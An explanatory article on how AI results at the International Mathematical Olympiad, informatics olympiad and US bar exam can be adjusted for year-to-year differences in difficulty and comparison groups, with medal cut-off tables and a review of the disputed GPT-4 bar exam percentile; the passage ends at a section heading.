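# Adjusting AI competition results for differences in difficulty from year to year

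## How olympiads are scored and why the year matters

Developers often test AI systems on competitions written for people, and the public usually sees the result as a score or a medal. Competitions that set new questions every year suit this because a system is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But the questions are harder in some years than in others, so a higher score than the year before is weak evidence of progress on its own. Adjusting for difficulty means working out how much of the change in score came from the test taker and how much from the test. The best-known case is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI results made headlines in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

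### The contest

The IMO is a yearly competition for students who have not yet started university. Seven countries took part in the first, in 1959. The 2026 competition in Shanghai had 117 teams and 666 contestants, both records, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). A country may send up to six students, who compete as individuals.

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books or calculators. The problems should be new, and no other competition may have used them. Participating countries propose them, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury made up of the team leaders picks the final six.

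Most of the work is writing proofs. Problem 4 of the IMO (2026) paper, for instance, describes a game in which one player makes a paper triangle and the other cuts it in two with a straight cut from a corner to the opposite side. The first player throws one piece away, and they repeat this with the remaining piece. The cutter wins if the triangle ever has an angle exactly equal to a target size, which both players know from the start. Contestants had to find every target size for which the cutter can force a win, and prove their answer.

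Each of the six solutions earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. Two markers, called coordinators, agree on each score with the leaders of the student's team, using a marking scheme that the jury approved before the contest. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to the jury. Partial credit exists but can be scarce. Evan Chen, a US team coach who was a coordinator in 2024, recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that most solutions to the problem he marked got 0, 1 or 7. Solving one more or one fewer problem can therefore change a contestant's total by a sixth of the maximum.

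The jury tries to arrange each day's problems in rising order of difficulty. Problems 1 and 4 are meant to be the easiest, 2 and 5 harder, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Chen's *MOHS hardness*, a guide in which he rates olympiad problems, pairs the problem numbers the same way. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the usual mix as two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

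The problems are arranged by expected difficulty, and that expectation can be wrong. Six students sat the 2026 papers for the United Kingdom, so the team could earn at most 42 points on each problem. According to the figures in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), the team scored all 42 on Problems 1 and 4 and 41 on Problem 5, but only 19 on Problem 2, which was supposed to be about as hard as Problem 5. It scored 11 on Problem 6 and 8 on Problem 3. Six students are a small sample, but the stronger US team also scored lower on Problem 2 (28 points) than on Problem 5 (38 points).

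The jury made a larger misjudgement in 2025. Evan Chen, again a coordinator, wrote out a full solution to that year's Problem 3 in about an hour. He normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. He immediately concluded that the jury had overestimated the problem's difficulty and that medal cutoffs would be high.

### Scores, cut-offs and percentiles

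An item is one problem or question on a test. The raw score is the number of points earned on one paper, before any adjustment. At the IMO it runs from 0 to 42. A cut-off is the lowest raw score that earns a particular medal that year. The jury sets the cut-offs after marking so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

The table shows how far the cut-offs have moved in four years. The figures up to 2025 come from the IMO's *Results* page. The British Mathematical Olympiad reported the 2026 cut-offs, and Joseph Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) gives the number of gold medals for that year.

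| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold cut-off | Silver cut-off | Bronze cut-off | Average raw score as a share of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 618 | 54 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 42.08% |
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 38.2% |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 43.77% |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 29 | 23 | 16 | – |

Earlier years varied more. In 1987 only a perfect score won gold. In 2021 the average score was 27.6% and gold required 24 points. In 2022 the average was 48.39%, nearly nine points higher, and gold required 34. The 2021 contest ran remotely, which may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that contestants improved that much in a year, so most of the difference must come from the difficulty of the problems.

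A percentile is the share of a stated group of test takers who scored below a given score. The group has to be named because a score that is ordinary among IMO contestants would be extraordinary among all school students. Conventions for handling ties also differ. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists 94.1% beside a score of 29, but that is the share of contestants who scored 29 or less. Because 55 contestants scored 29 or more, the share who scored below 29 was 91.7%. Scores also cluster, and in 2026, 44 contestants scored exactly 22 points, one short of silver, so one more point would have moved any of them past the other 43.

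The remaining two terms, ability and difficulty, refer to quantities that nobody observes directly. Ability is what a test is meant to measure, and examiners can only estimate it from results. Difficulty is how much ability an item requires. In statistical models, it is the ability at which the chance of success on the item is one half.

A single number can misrepresent the difficulty of a whole paper. In the table of results, the average score makes 2022 look like an easier year than 2025. But only 44 of 589 contestants (about 7%) reached 34 points in 2022, while 72 of 630 (about 11%) reached 35 in 2025. The 2025 paper was harder for the middle of the field and easier for the top, so the comparison that matters for an AI system depends on where it ranks in the field.

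### The AI results

Google DeepMind announced the first of the three headline results in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six 2024 problems with full marks, scoring 28 points, one below the gold cut-off. They solved the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules.

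The systems worked under very different conditions from the human contestants. People first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language. The systems then needed only minutes for one of the problems, but the rest took them as long as three days.

In 2025 two companies each reported 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off, after their systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's attempt. This time the system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. They confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the system or how the company had run it.

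OpenAI arranged its own marking. According to its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then all agreed on the scores. Scientific American reported that the system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or mathematical software.

Giving AI models the same time as students does not make the conditions equal. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that AI models often produce many solutions and submit the one they rate best. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only their best attempt. She also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation could not verify how much computing power the companies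 had used or whether people had helped.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved a perfect score of 42 points, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), and Huawei announced the same score for its own system. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set period. RedNote said that the IMO's organisers had marked the solutions and that the rules forbade any human intervention.

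### One score, two unknowns

The raw scores of 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 suggest steady progress of one problem a year. Relative to the gold cut-off, however, the 2024 score was one point below, the 2025 score was level, and the 2026 score was 13 points above. By this measure, there was very little progress between 2024 and 2025 and a great deal in the following year.

A raw score depends on both the system's ability and the difficulty of the exam paper. The two are confounded, meaning that their effects cannot be separated using the score alone. One paper gives one total, which is a single equation with two unknowns. A second paper adds another equation, but it also adds a new unknown difficulty and, if the system has changed in the meantime, a new unknown ability.

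A system's score can rise from one year to the next even if the system hasn't improved. Suppose a system solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none above it. On a paper with four problems below that level, it scores 28. The next year's jury misjudges one problem, as the 2025 jury did with Problem 3, and five of the six now fall below that level. The same system scores 35, and its makers can announce a gold medal.

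The change between 2024 and 2025 was less stark. Google's 2025 system needed no human translator and finished in hours, while its 2024 systems had taken days. Neither improvement shows in the raw score. A score can therefore understate progress as well as overstate it, and a hard year could hide an improvement completely.

The average score of human contestants rose from 38.2% of the maximum in 2024 to 43.77% in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 paper was easier. But many of the students were different people, so a stronger field could also explain the rise. Using the average to measure difficulty assumes that the field was about equally strong in both years, which is probably close to true for contests a year apart. Applying the result to AI also assumes that a paper that is easier for students is easier for machines.

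AI results are also often questioned over marking and contamination. A stricter marker who took one point off either of the 2025 results would have turned gold into silver, so it matters whether IMO coordinators or a company's own graders did the marking. Contamination means that a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. Both affect whether a system earned its score on that year's paper. Even if every mark were correct and every problem unseen, differences in difficulty would still confound comparisons between years. A score of 28 earned a gold medal with four points to spare in 2021, but only a bronze in 2022.

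People who follow these results deal with the problem in four ways. Some trust the medal or the percentile, reasoning that human contestants sat the same paper and a hard year lowers their scores too. Others look at which problems the system solved and how hard each one was, instead of the total score. A more statistical approach is to put all years on a common scale, using problems or test takers that two papers share. And some consider the differences between papers minor compared with how much AI systems improve from one year to the next.

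## The view that a medal or percentile already corrects for difficulty

The simplest response to differences in difficulty between papers is that medals already account for them. The IMO jury sets medal cut-offs by rank, so the cut-offs fall when a hard paper lowers everyone's scores. On this view, an AI system that reaches the gold cut-off has matched roughly the top twelfth of that year's contestants, whether that took 24 points or 34.

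The argument assumes that a harder exam lowers every contestant's raw score, but that stronger contestants still outscore weaker ones. Ranks, percentiles and medals then stay the same. Testing specialists rely on the same idea in equipercentile equating, which treats scores on two tests as equivalent if the same share of test takers scored below each.

The IMO's record fits this view well. Between 1986 and 2024, the gold cut-off ranged from 24 to 42 points, while the share of contestants who won gold stayed between 6.3% and 9.6%, based on the IMO results table.

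Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, when 58 of 609 contestants did better. In 2025, according to the IMO rankings, 147 of 630 contestants scored more than 28, and in 2026, 55 of 666 did. A score of 28 would have earned silver in all three years, so a percentile carries more information than a medal.

The British team's results show the same thing. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists the team as 16th of 110 countries, with 178 points. In 2026 the team came equal eighth of 117 with 15 points fewer, which would suggest a decline if only raw scores were compared.

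### The view in use

AI companies present their results in terms of medals. Google DeepMind (2025) said that about 8% of IMO contestants receive gold, and contrasted its new gold-medal standard with its silver-medal standard of the year before. OpenAI announced a total of 35 points, "enough for gold" (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

Researchers also use medal cut-offs to compare models, which can reveal differences that raw scores don't show. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, tested SU-01, a fairly small model they had trained for olympiad problems. When it could repeatedly check and revise its proofs, it scored 35 points on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That score was exactly the gold cut-off at the IMO, but at the American contest it was ten points above the cut-off and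 equalled the best human score among 340 competitors.

Li and colleagues' results on the International Physics Olympiad allow a rough test of this view. They tested nine models, including SU-01, on the 2024 and 2025 exams and averaged each model's scores over eight attempts per exam. The same models took both exams, so improvement cannot explain any change in their scores. If the gold cut-off fully corrected for difficulty, the models' scores should have fallen by about 1.1 points, as the cut-off did (from 20.8 to 19.7).

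All nine models scored lower on the 2025 paper, with a median fall of 3.2 points. The gold cut-off also fell, but only by about a third as much, and eight of the nine models fell by more than the cut-off did. Three models, P1-30B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade-2, beat the cut-off in 2024 and missed it in 2025. Contamination may explain part of the gap, since the 2024 problems had been public for longer. The 2025 paper may also have been harder for machines than for students, in which case a human cut-off would correct too little.

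### How the jury sets the cut-offs

The jury may give medals to more than half the contestants only if at least two-thirds of its members agree. With the 1:2:3 ratio, a sixth of the medals are gold, so if half the contestants get medals, a twelfth of all contestants (8.3%) get gold.

In the 2026 contest, for example, half of the 666 contestants was 333, but contestants with equal scores must get the same medal, so the jury could not award exactly 333 medals. The nearest possible totals were 313 and 349. The jury chose 349, which needed the two-thirds majority. An exact 1:2:3 split would have been about 58 golds, 116 silvers and 175 bronzes. The closest possible split was 55, 105 and 189.

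Since 2015, jury members have debated and voted on the options using bar charts of how many medals each would produce, without seeing the scores. The aim was to stop team leaders from voting in their own students' interest. The jury therefore also chooses a number of medals, which determines the cut-off in points, as the rank-based view assumes.

The jury still has some discretion. Myers compared the rule with every choice the jury has made since 1986 and shows that more than half the contestants won medals in 17 of the 41 contests up to 2026. The two-thirds requirement also dates from 2015. The total went over half only once between 2015 and 2022, but it did so every year from 2023 to 2026. This makes little difference to gold, because the 16 medals above half in 2026 allowed fewer than three extra golds.

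To see how the jury's choices compare with a fixed procedure, Myers worked out which gold and silver cut-offs seven different formulas would have produced. His preferred formula takes the numbers of golds, silvers and bronzes (g, s and b) and chooses the cut-offs that make this sum as small as possible:

2g/s + s/2g + 3g/b + b/3g + 3s/2b + 2b/3s

The terms form pairs of a number and its reciprocal, such as 2g/s and s/2g. Each pair adds up to at least 2, so the whole sum is at least 6. It equals 6 only when the ratio is 1:2:3.

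In some years the jury departed from most of the formulas. In 2023 it awarded 54 golds, while six of the seven formulas would have given 45 or 49. In 2015 it awarded 39, while three formulas would have given 54. In 2024 three formulas would have given 46 golds instead of 58, which would have left Google's 28 points at least two points short of gold instead of one. That difference could matter a great deal to a contestant near the line, but it is small compared with the ten-point rise in the gold cut-off between 2021 and 2022.

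### The tie at 35 points

In 2025, ties were a bigger problem than discretion. The 72 golds went to 11.4% of contestants, the highest share since 1981, and 46 of the 72 winners tied at 35 points.

The cause was Problem 6. According to figures Willison gives, only six contestants solved it completely and only 55 others got any points for it. Students who solved everything else therefore tended to finish on 35. All three British gold medallists got full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6, as did Google's and OpenAI's systems.

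A gold cut-off of 35 produced 72 golds, and a cut-off of 36 would have produced 26, with no option in between. A sixth of that year's 321 medals is 53.5, so 72 was too many by 18.5 and 26 was too few by 27.5. With the other cut-offs unchanged, Myers's preferred sum is 6.27 for 72 golds and 7.82 for 26. Two of his seven formulas would have given fewer silvers than the jury did, but all seven give 72 golds, so the large number of golds was not a sign of leniency.

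Even so, a gold cut-off one point higher would have turned both AI golds and all three British golds into silvers, with no change to any proof or mark. A defender of rank-based reporting can accept this and replace the medal with counts of how many contestants finished above, level with and below a given score. The table gives these counts for the gold cut-off in four contests. The 2005 counts come from Myers's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2005 (Merida, Mexico) Scores*, and the 2026 counts follow from the ranks on the IMO site. The last column counts half of the tied contestants as below the cut-off, a common way of handling ties.

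| Year | Gold cut-off | Above | Level | Below | Percentile with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 34 (6.6%) | 8 (1.6%) | 471 (91.8%) | 92.6% |
| 2024 | 29 | 46 (7.6%) | 12 (2.0%) | 551 (90.5%) | 91.5% |
| 2025 | 35 | 26 (4.1%) | 46 (7.3%) | 558 (88.6%) | 92.2% |
| 2026 | 29 | 39 (5.9%) | 16 (2.4%) | 611 (91.7%) | 92.9% |

With ties split, the gold cut-off hardly moved in 2025. The number of golds was unusually high that year because many students scored exactly at the cut-off.

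AI progress also looks different when measured by counting contestants. Between 2024 and 2025, the leading AI result improved by only one point relative to the gold cut-off. But the share of contestants who scored higher than the AI fell from 9.5% to 4.1%, although another 7.3% tied with it in 2025. In 2026, AI systems scored 42, the maximum, so no contestant could score higher.

### Cut-offs at the informatics olympiad

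The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest in programming, has fewer problems with ties because contestants attempt six tasks worth 100 points each, and partial credit can be as fine as hundredths of a point. About half of the contestants receive medals, again in the ratio 1:2:3. The figures below come from the contest's statistics for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold cut-off | Silver cut-off | Bronze cut-off |
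|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 351 | 30 (8.5%) | 333.50 | 230.00 | 153.00 |
| 2024 | 362 | 34 (9.4%) | 359.71 | 289.31 | 216.97 |
| 2025 | 330 | 28 (8.5%) | 438.30 | 338.01 | 252.00 |

The gold cut-off rose by 105 points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of golds was the same in both years. A score of 400 would have won gold comfortably in 2023 but silver in 2025. Students are unlikely to have improved that much in two years, so most of the rise probably came from easier tasks or more generous partial credit. A company that compared its system's raw scores over the same period could have mistaken the effect of such changes for an improvement in the system.

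Top scores seem to have fallen again in 2026. The winner in Tashkent scored 498.27 points (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026), only 60 more than the previous year's gold cut-off. The 2024 winner had a perfect 600, according to IT-Online. A system with 499 points would have beaten every student in 2026 but not in 2024. In a diary published in *IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026), a Swiss contestant called the second day's tasks "way more difficult" than the first day's.

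The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) treat medal standards as something people outside the official contest can meet. According to IOI minutes, in 2025 they discussed parallel contests in which any student could pay to attempt the same problems and earn a certificate of "gold-level performance". These entrants would not affect the official medal boundaries. The organisers had also invited companies to test their AI systems against the human contestants.

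However, the standard for gold varies by subject. At the chemistry olympiad, gold goes to the top 10–12% of contestants, and in 2026 it went to 41 of 363, or 11.3%, according to the International Chemistry Olympiad's *IChO 58 SC Protocol Final* (2026). Nearly 63% of contestants won a medal of some kind. A system with gold in both chemistry and mathematics has therefore met two different standards, and a percentile would show the difference.

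### What a total leaves out

A rank depends only on the total, and different sets of solutions can give the same total. In 2025 a contestant who missed Problem 1 instead of Problem 6 would also have had 35 points and a gold medal. This hardly matters for a student, since the medal is meant to reward the total, but people who follow AI usually want to know whether a system can now do something that earlier systems could not. Epoch AI objected to the 2025 golds because, it argued, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

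Companies could answer much of this by publishing the mark for each problem next to the percentile, as the IMO does for its contestants. But interpreting the marks still requires judging how hard each problem was, and ranks were attractive partly because they avoided that judgement.

Ranks also stop showing differences in ability at the ceiling, the top of a test's range. In 1987, gold at the IMO required a perfect score, and 22 students had one. In 2026, RedNote's and Huawei's AI systems reached the ceiling with 42 points. The IMO rankings put a score of 39 in ninth place that year, so at most eight students can have matched that perfect score. If either company's next system also scores 42, its rank will not show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the current one.

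A perfect score still supports the limited claim that no contestant did better on that paper. To compare systems beyond that point, a contest's maximum score must be higher than its best human score. The gap was about 100 points at the 2026 IOI and zero at the 2024 IOI.

### A field that changes

Everything so far assumes that the contestants are about equally strong each year. If better training improved all of them by the same amount, their ranks relative to each other would stay the same, but an unchanged AI system would rank lower.

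Changes in the field of contestants make this a serious weakness over decades. In 1988 there were 268 contestants from 49 countries, and 17 won gold. In 2026 there were 666 from 117 countries, and 55 won gold. Gold became easier to win if the countries that joined later sent mostly weaker teams, but it may have become harder if training improved everywhere. The share of contestants winning gold stayed close to a twelfth throughout this growth, so it doesn't show whether gold became easier or harder to win.

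The effect is much smaller between neighbouring years. The field grew by 36 contestants between 2025 and 2026. Even if none of the additional students could have won a medal, a twelfth of the field would have grown by only three people. If the students' overall standard also holds steady, a percentile corrects for most of the difference in how hard students found papers set one or two years apart.

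A medal or percentile also depends on who competes. Each country can send only six students to the IMO, so the seventh-best student in a very strong country stays at home, even if they would have beaten most of the contestants. The top twelfth of the IMO field is therefore not the same as the best 50 or so students in the world. The choice of comparison group can matter far more on tests that admit a broader range of people, such as the American bar exam.

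## The bar exam claim and the choice of comparison group

Most American states require people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores as 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 and 213 for GPT-3.5. The top-10% figure spread quickly through newspapers and the legal profession, but it came from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of candidates.

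### The exam and its scale

The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and 39 of 56 US jurisdictions used in early 2022. Legal researchers Katz, Bommarito and colleagues ran it for OpenAI and describe the work in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). The table shows the points they gave GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT on each part of the exam.

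| Part | Questions | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 6 hours | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 6 | 3 hours | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance tasks | 2 | 3 hours | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 208 | 12 hours | 400 | 297 | 213 |

In the performance tasks, candidates do legal work, such as writing a memo, using only the documents provided. OpenAI's total for GPT-4 is one point higher because it includes 158 points for multiple choice. Pass marks range from 260 to 273 by state, so GPT-4 passed everywhere on either total.

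Some sittings of the exam have harder questions than others. The NCBE corrects for this by equating, which means converting scores from different versions of a test so that they can be used interchangeably. Reshetar (2022), the NCBE's director of assessment and research, explains that every exam includes some multiple-choice questions from earlier exams. Candidates' answers to these show how strong the group is compared with previous groups. If a group does as well as usual on the old questions but worse on the new ones, the new ones were probably harder, and the conversion adjusts for that. In an example from The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, 132 points on an easier version earn the same scaled score as 130 on a harder one.

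Graders mark the essays relative to one another, so a top mark in one sitting is not strictly equal to a top mark in another. The marks are then rescaled to have the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores of the same state's candidates. If those candidates average 135 on the multiple-choice section, their essay scores will also average 135.

A score of 298 should therefore represent the same performance in any sitting. Its percentile can still change from one sitting to the next because it depends on the other candidates.

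### February and July candidates

The exam takes place every February and July. Most new law graduates take it in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. By Reshetar's figures, about 62% of the February 2019 candidates had failed before, compared with about 23% in July. The average multiple-choice score was 134.0 in February and 141.1 in July. Because the scores were equated for difficulty, differences between the candidates must account for most of that gap. Even first-time candidates scored lower in February, averaging 135.6 compared with 145.1 in July.

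Repeaters still make up a much larger share of candidates in February than in July. NCBE (2026) estimated that about 71% of the February 2026 candidates were repeaters, while the share in July 2026 was about 24%, according to NCBE figures.

OpenAI gave no source for its bar exam percentile, although it cited score distributions for other exams. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for one. He had reason to doubt the figure, since half of the exam's points come from writing and GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-3.5 on several other writing tests. For example, both models scored at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate courses.

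Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues. They had looked up GPT-4's score in "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" and found it was approaching the 90th percentile. The NCBE published no such charts for the Uniform Bar Exam, but Illinois published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 was just outside the top 10% even among those test-takers. On the July 2018 chart, 300 is at the 70th percentile.

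### Martínez's recalculation

Martínez compared the same scores with four groups. The percentiles in the table are all approximate.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays and performance tasks (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
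| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated their scores by assuming a normal distribution, a bell curve defined by its average and standard deviation (a measure of spread). First-time candidates averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice section in 2019. He assumed the same average for the essays, because the NCBE scales them to match the multiple-choice section, which gave an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

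He worked out the standard deviation, σ, from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who fell below it:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them on a normal curve with that share of failures. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

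To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This excluded about 31% of first-time candidates and left 69%. GPT-4 had outscored 62% of all first-time candidates, including the 31% who failed, so it beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. He reports this figure in his table and results, but reports the 48th percentile in his abstract. The abstract's figure may come from a score of 300, for which the same calculation gives 48%.

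Some of these assumptions may be slightly wrong. The average of 143.8 covers first-time candidates in both sittings. Using Reshetar's July average of 145.1 with the same spread would lower GPT-4 from the 62nd to about the 59th percentile. The last group leaves out lawyers who passed on a later attempt. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's percentile, since repeaters tend to score lower. For the separate parts of the exam, Martínez also had to assume that everyone who scored below 135 on one part had failed overall, which he acknowledges is implausible.

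The normal curve seems a reasonable approximation. The Bar Examiner (2025) gives an average of 140.3 and a standard deviation of 17.0 for the multiple-choice section in July 2022. On a normal curve with those values, 158 is at the 85th percentile, one point below its place on the Illinois chart. With the July 2025 values, 142.4 and 17.9, it is at the 81st, so a model with the same equated score would have lost four percentile points in three years because the candidates changed.

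The choice of group also affects how large the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks. GPT-4 scored 85 points more, and OpenAI reported a rise of about 80 percentile points, from the 10th to the 90th. Martínez's estimates give a rise of 67 percentile points against July candidates, 60 against first-time candidates and 45 against those who passed. The group matters less near the top of the scale. A score of 340 is at the 99th percentile or higher on both Illinois charts, and at the 90th even among those who passed.

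### Doubts about the score

Martínez then checked the score itself by repeating the multiple-choice test with Katz and colleagues' procedure, but with 50 runs instead of 18. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the 75.7% they had found.

The prompt made more difference. With a bare request to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, equivalent to a scaled score of about 150. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%, or about 164. Those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates. The choice of prompt could therefore change GPT-4's multiple-choice percentile by 25 points, slightly more than the choice between February and July candidates changed its percentile on the whole exam.

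The written half is harder to check. NCBE graders follow detailed guidelines, receive training, and practise on 30 sample essays until they mark consistently. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's answers themselves, knowing that GPT-4 had written them. They compared its answers with "representative good answers" published by state bar authorities, but Martínez points out that nobody outside those authorities knows what marks the published answers received. He calculates that if GPT-4's true written score were nine points lower, it would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half.

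Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, for both the essays and the performance tasks, and its 84 and 56 points are also 70% of the maximum for each part. In a real sitting, the points for a 4.2 would depend on how other candidates in the state had done. The 140 points for writing are therefore not a scaled score in the NCBE's sense, and comparing them with real candidates' scores is less reliable than comparing the multiple-choice results. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each part of an essay question separately, after finding that this produced more detailed answers.

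Another possible problem is that GPT-4's training data contained the test questions. OpenAI checked and told the researchers that it had found none of them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of AI on the multiple-choice section, points out that nobody outside the company can verify this.

### The researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion when an early version of his paper appeared in May 2023. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they stood by the 90th percentile figure and called it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning.

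Neither point justifies using a February chart. Discarding high essay scores would give a more cautious estimate of GPT-4's score, but the February candidates would still be atypical. The pandemic may have shifted scores in the direction claimed, but the shift looks small. The average July multiple-choice score fell by only 0.8 points between 2019 and 2022, while the gap between February and July 2019 was 7.1 points. Martínez's July chart also dates from before the pandemic, so his 68th percentile has the same advantage.

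Their defence of the essay marks is stronger. In the final paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process. They say that they marked conservatively and that colleagues who read a sample of the answers gave the same marks or higher ones. Their main conclusion, that GPT-4 had passed, leaves plenty of room for error because its 297 points were 27 above the most common pass mark. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass. The main text of the final paper compares GPT-4 with pass marks and average candidates, and does not repeat the 90th-percentile claim.

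Oranje (2023), who managed the NCBE's assessment programmes, repeated the figure in the organisation's magazine and noted that Martínez had questioned it. He applied it only to the multiple-choice section, for which the Illinois charts give the 95th percentile for February and the 86th for July.

Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions made the conversion difficult. The conversion is easier now that The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics* include national distributions for the Uniform Bar Exam.

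### Percentiles in contests

The bar exam percentile used a comparable score but a misleading comparison group. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem with the American Mathematics Competitions, multiple-choice contests for school students that report raw scores out of 150. GPT-4 scored 60 on the 2022 AMC 12, the paper for the oldest students. The score distribution for that year was not yet available, so OpenAI used the distributions for two papers from November 2021. It reported the widest percentile range they allowed, 45th to 66th, and warned that the uncertainty was probably large. The comparison group was suitable, but a score of 60 in 2022 is equivalent to a 60 in 2021 only if the papers were equally hard.

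A percentile from the same year's contest avoids this problem, but readers still need to know which group and sitting it refers to and where the distribution came from. OpenAI could have said that GPT-4's bar exam score was close to the 90th percentile of people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019, according to the state's chart. Lawyers who knew how many February candidates were retaking the exam could then have judged the figure.

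## The view that results must be read problem by problem

A percentile shows where an AI system would have placed among the contestants, but not which problems it solved. In two articles for Epoch AI, one shortly before the 2025 IMO and one about three weeks after it, Greg Burnham argued that the problems matter more than the placing. He asked how hard each problem was, whether earlier systems could have solved it, and how the proof worked.

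### Burnham's forecasts

In the first Epoch AI article, Burnham called medals "a fickle metric". He argued that the gold cut-off depends only on how students score, while people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons. A gold medal would mean little if the problems happened to suit AI systems.

He was mainly looking for creativity, meaning the ability to come up with something new instead of applying background knowledge. His example of success without creativity was AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 of 2024. The problem is to prove that any function with one property must also have another. A person would normally build up general facts about such functions until the result followed. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, which produced a long and tedious case-by-case proof. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers looks like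 AlphaProof's.

Burnham made separate forecasts for AlphaProof and for large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. At the time, the best publicly available LLMs could solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO.

| Possible result | What Burnham thought it would show | His probability |
|---|---|---|
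| AlphaProof wins gold with long, mechanical proofs | Little or nothing new | Almost 70% |
| AlphaProof solves problems creatively | A new ability | 5% |
| An LLM solves three problems | Continued gradual progress at writing proofs | 60% |
| An LLM solves Problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | At least a leap in writing proofs, and far more if the solution is creative | 5% |

Google's and OpenAI's 2025 systems were both LLMs that solved Problem 3. That put the result in the last row, an outcome Burnham had thought very unlikely.

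### Why the gold medals did not impress him

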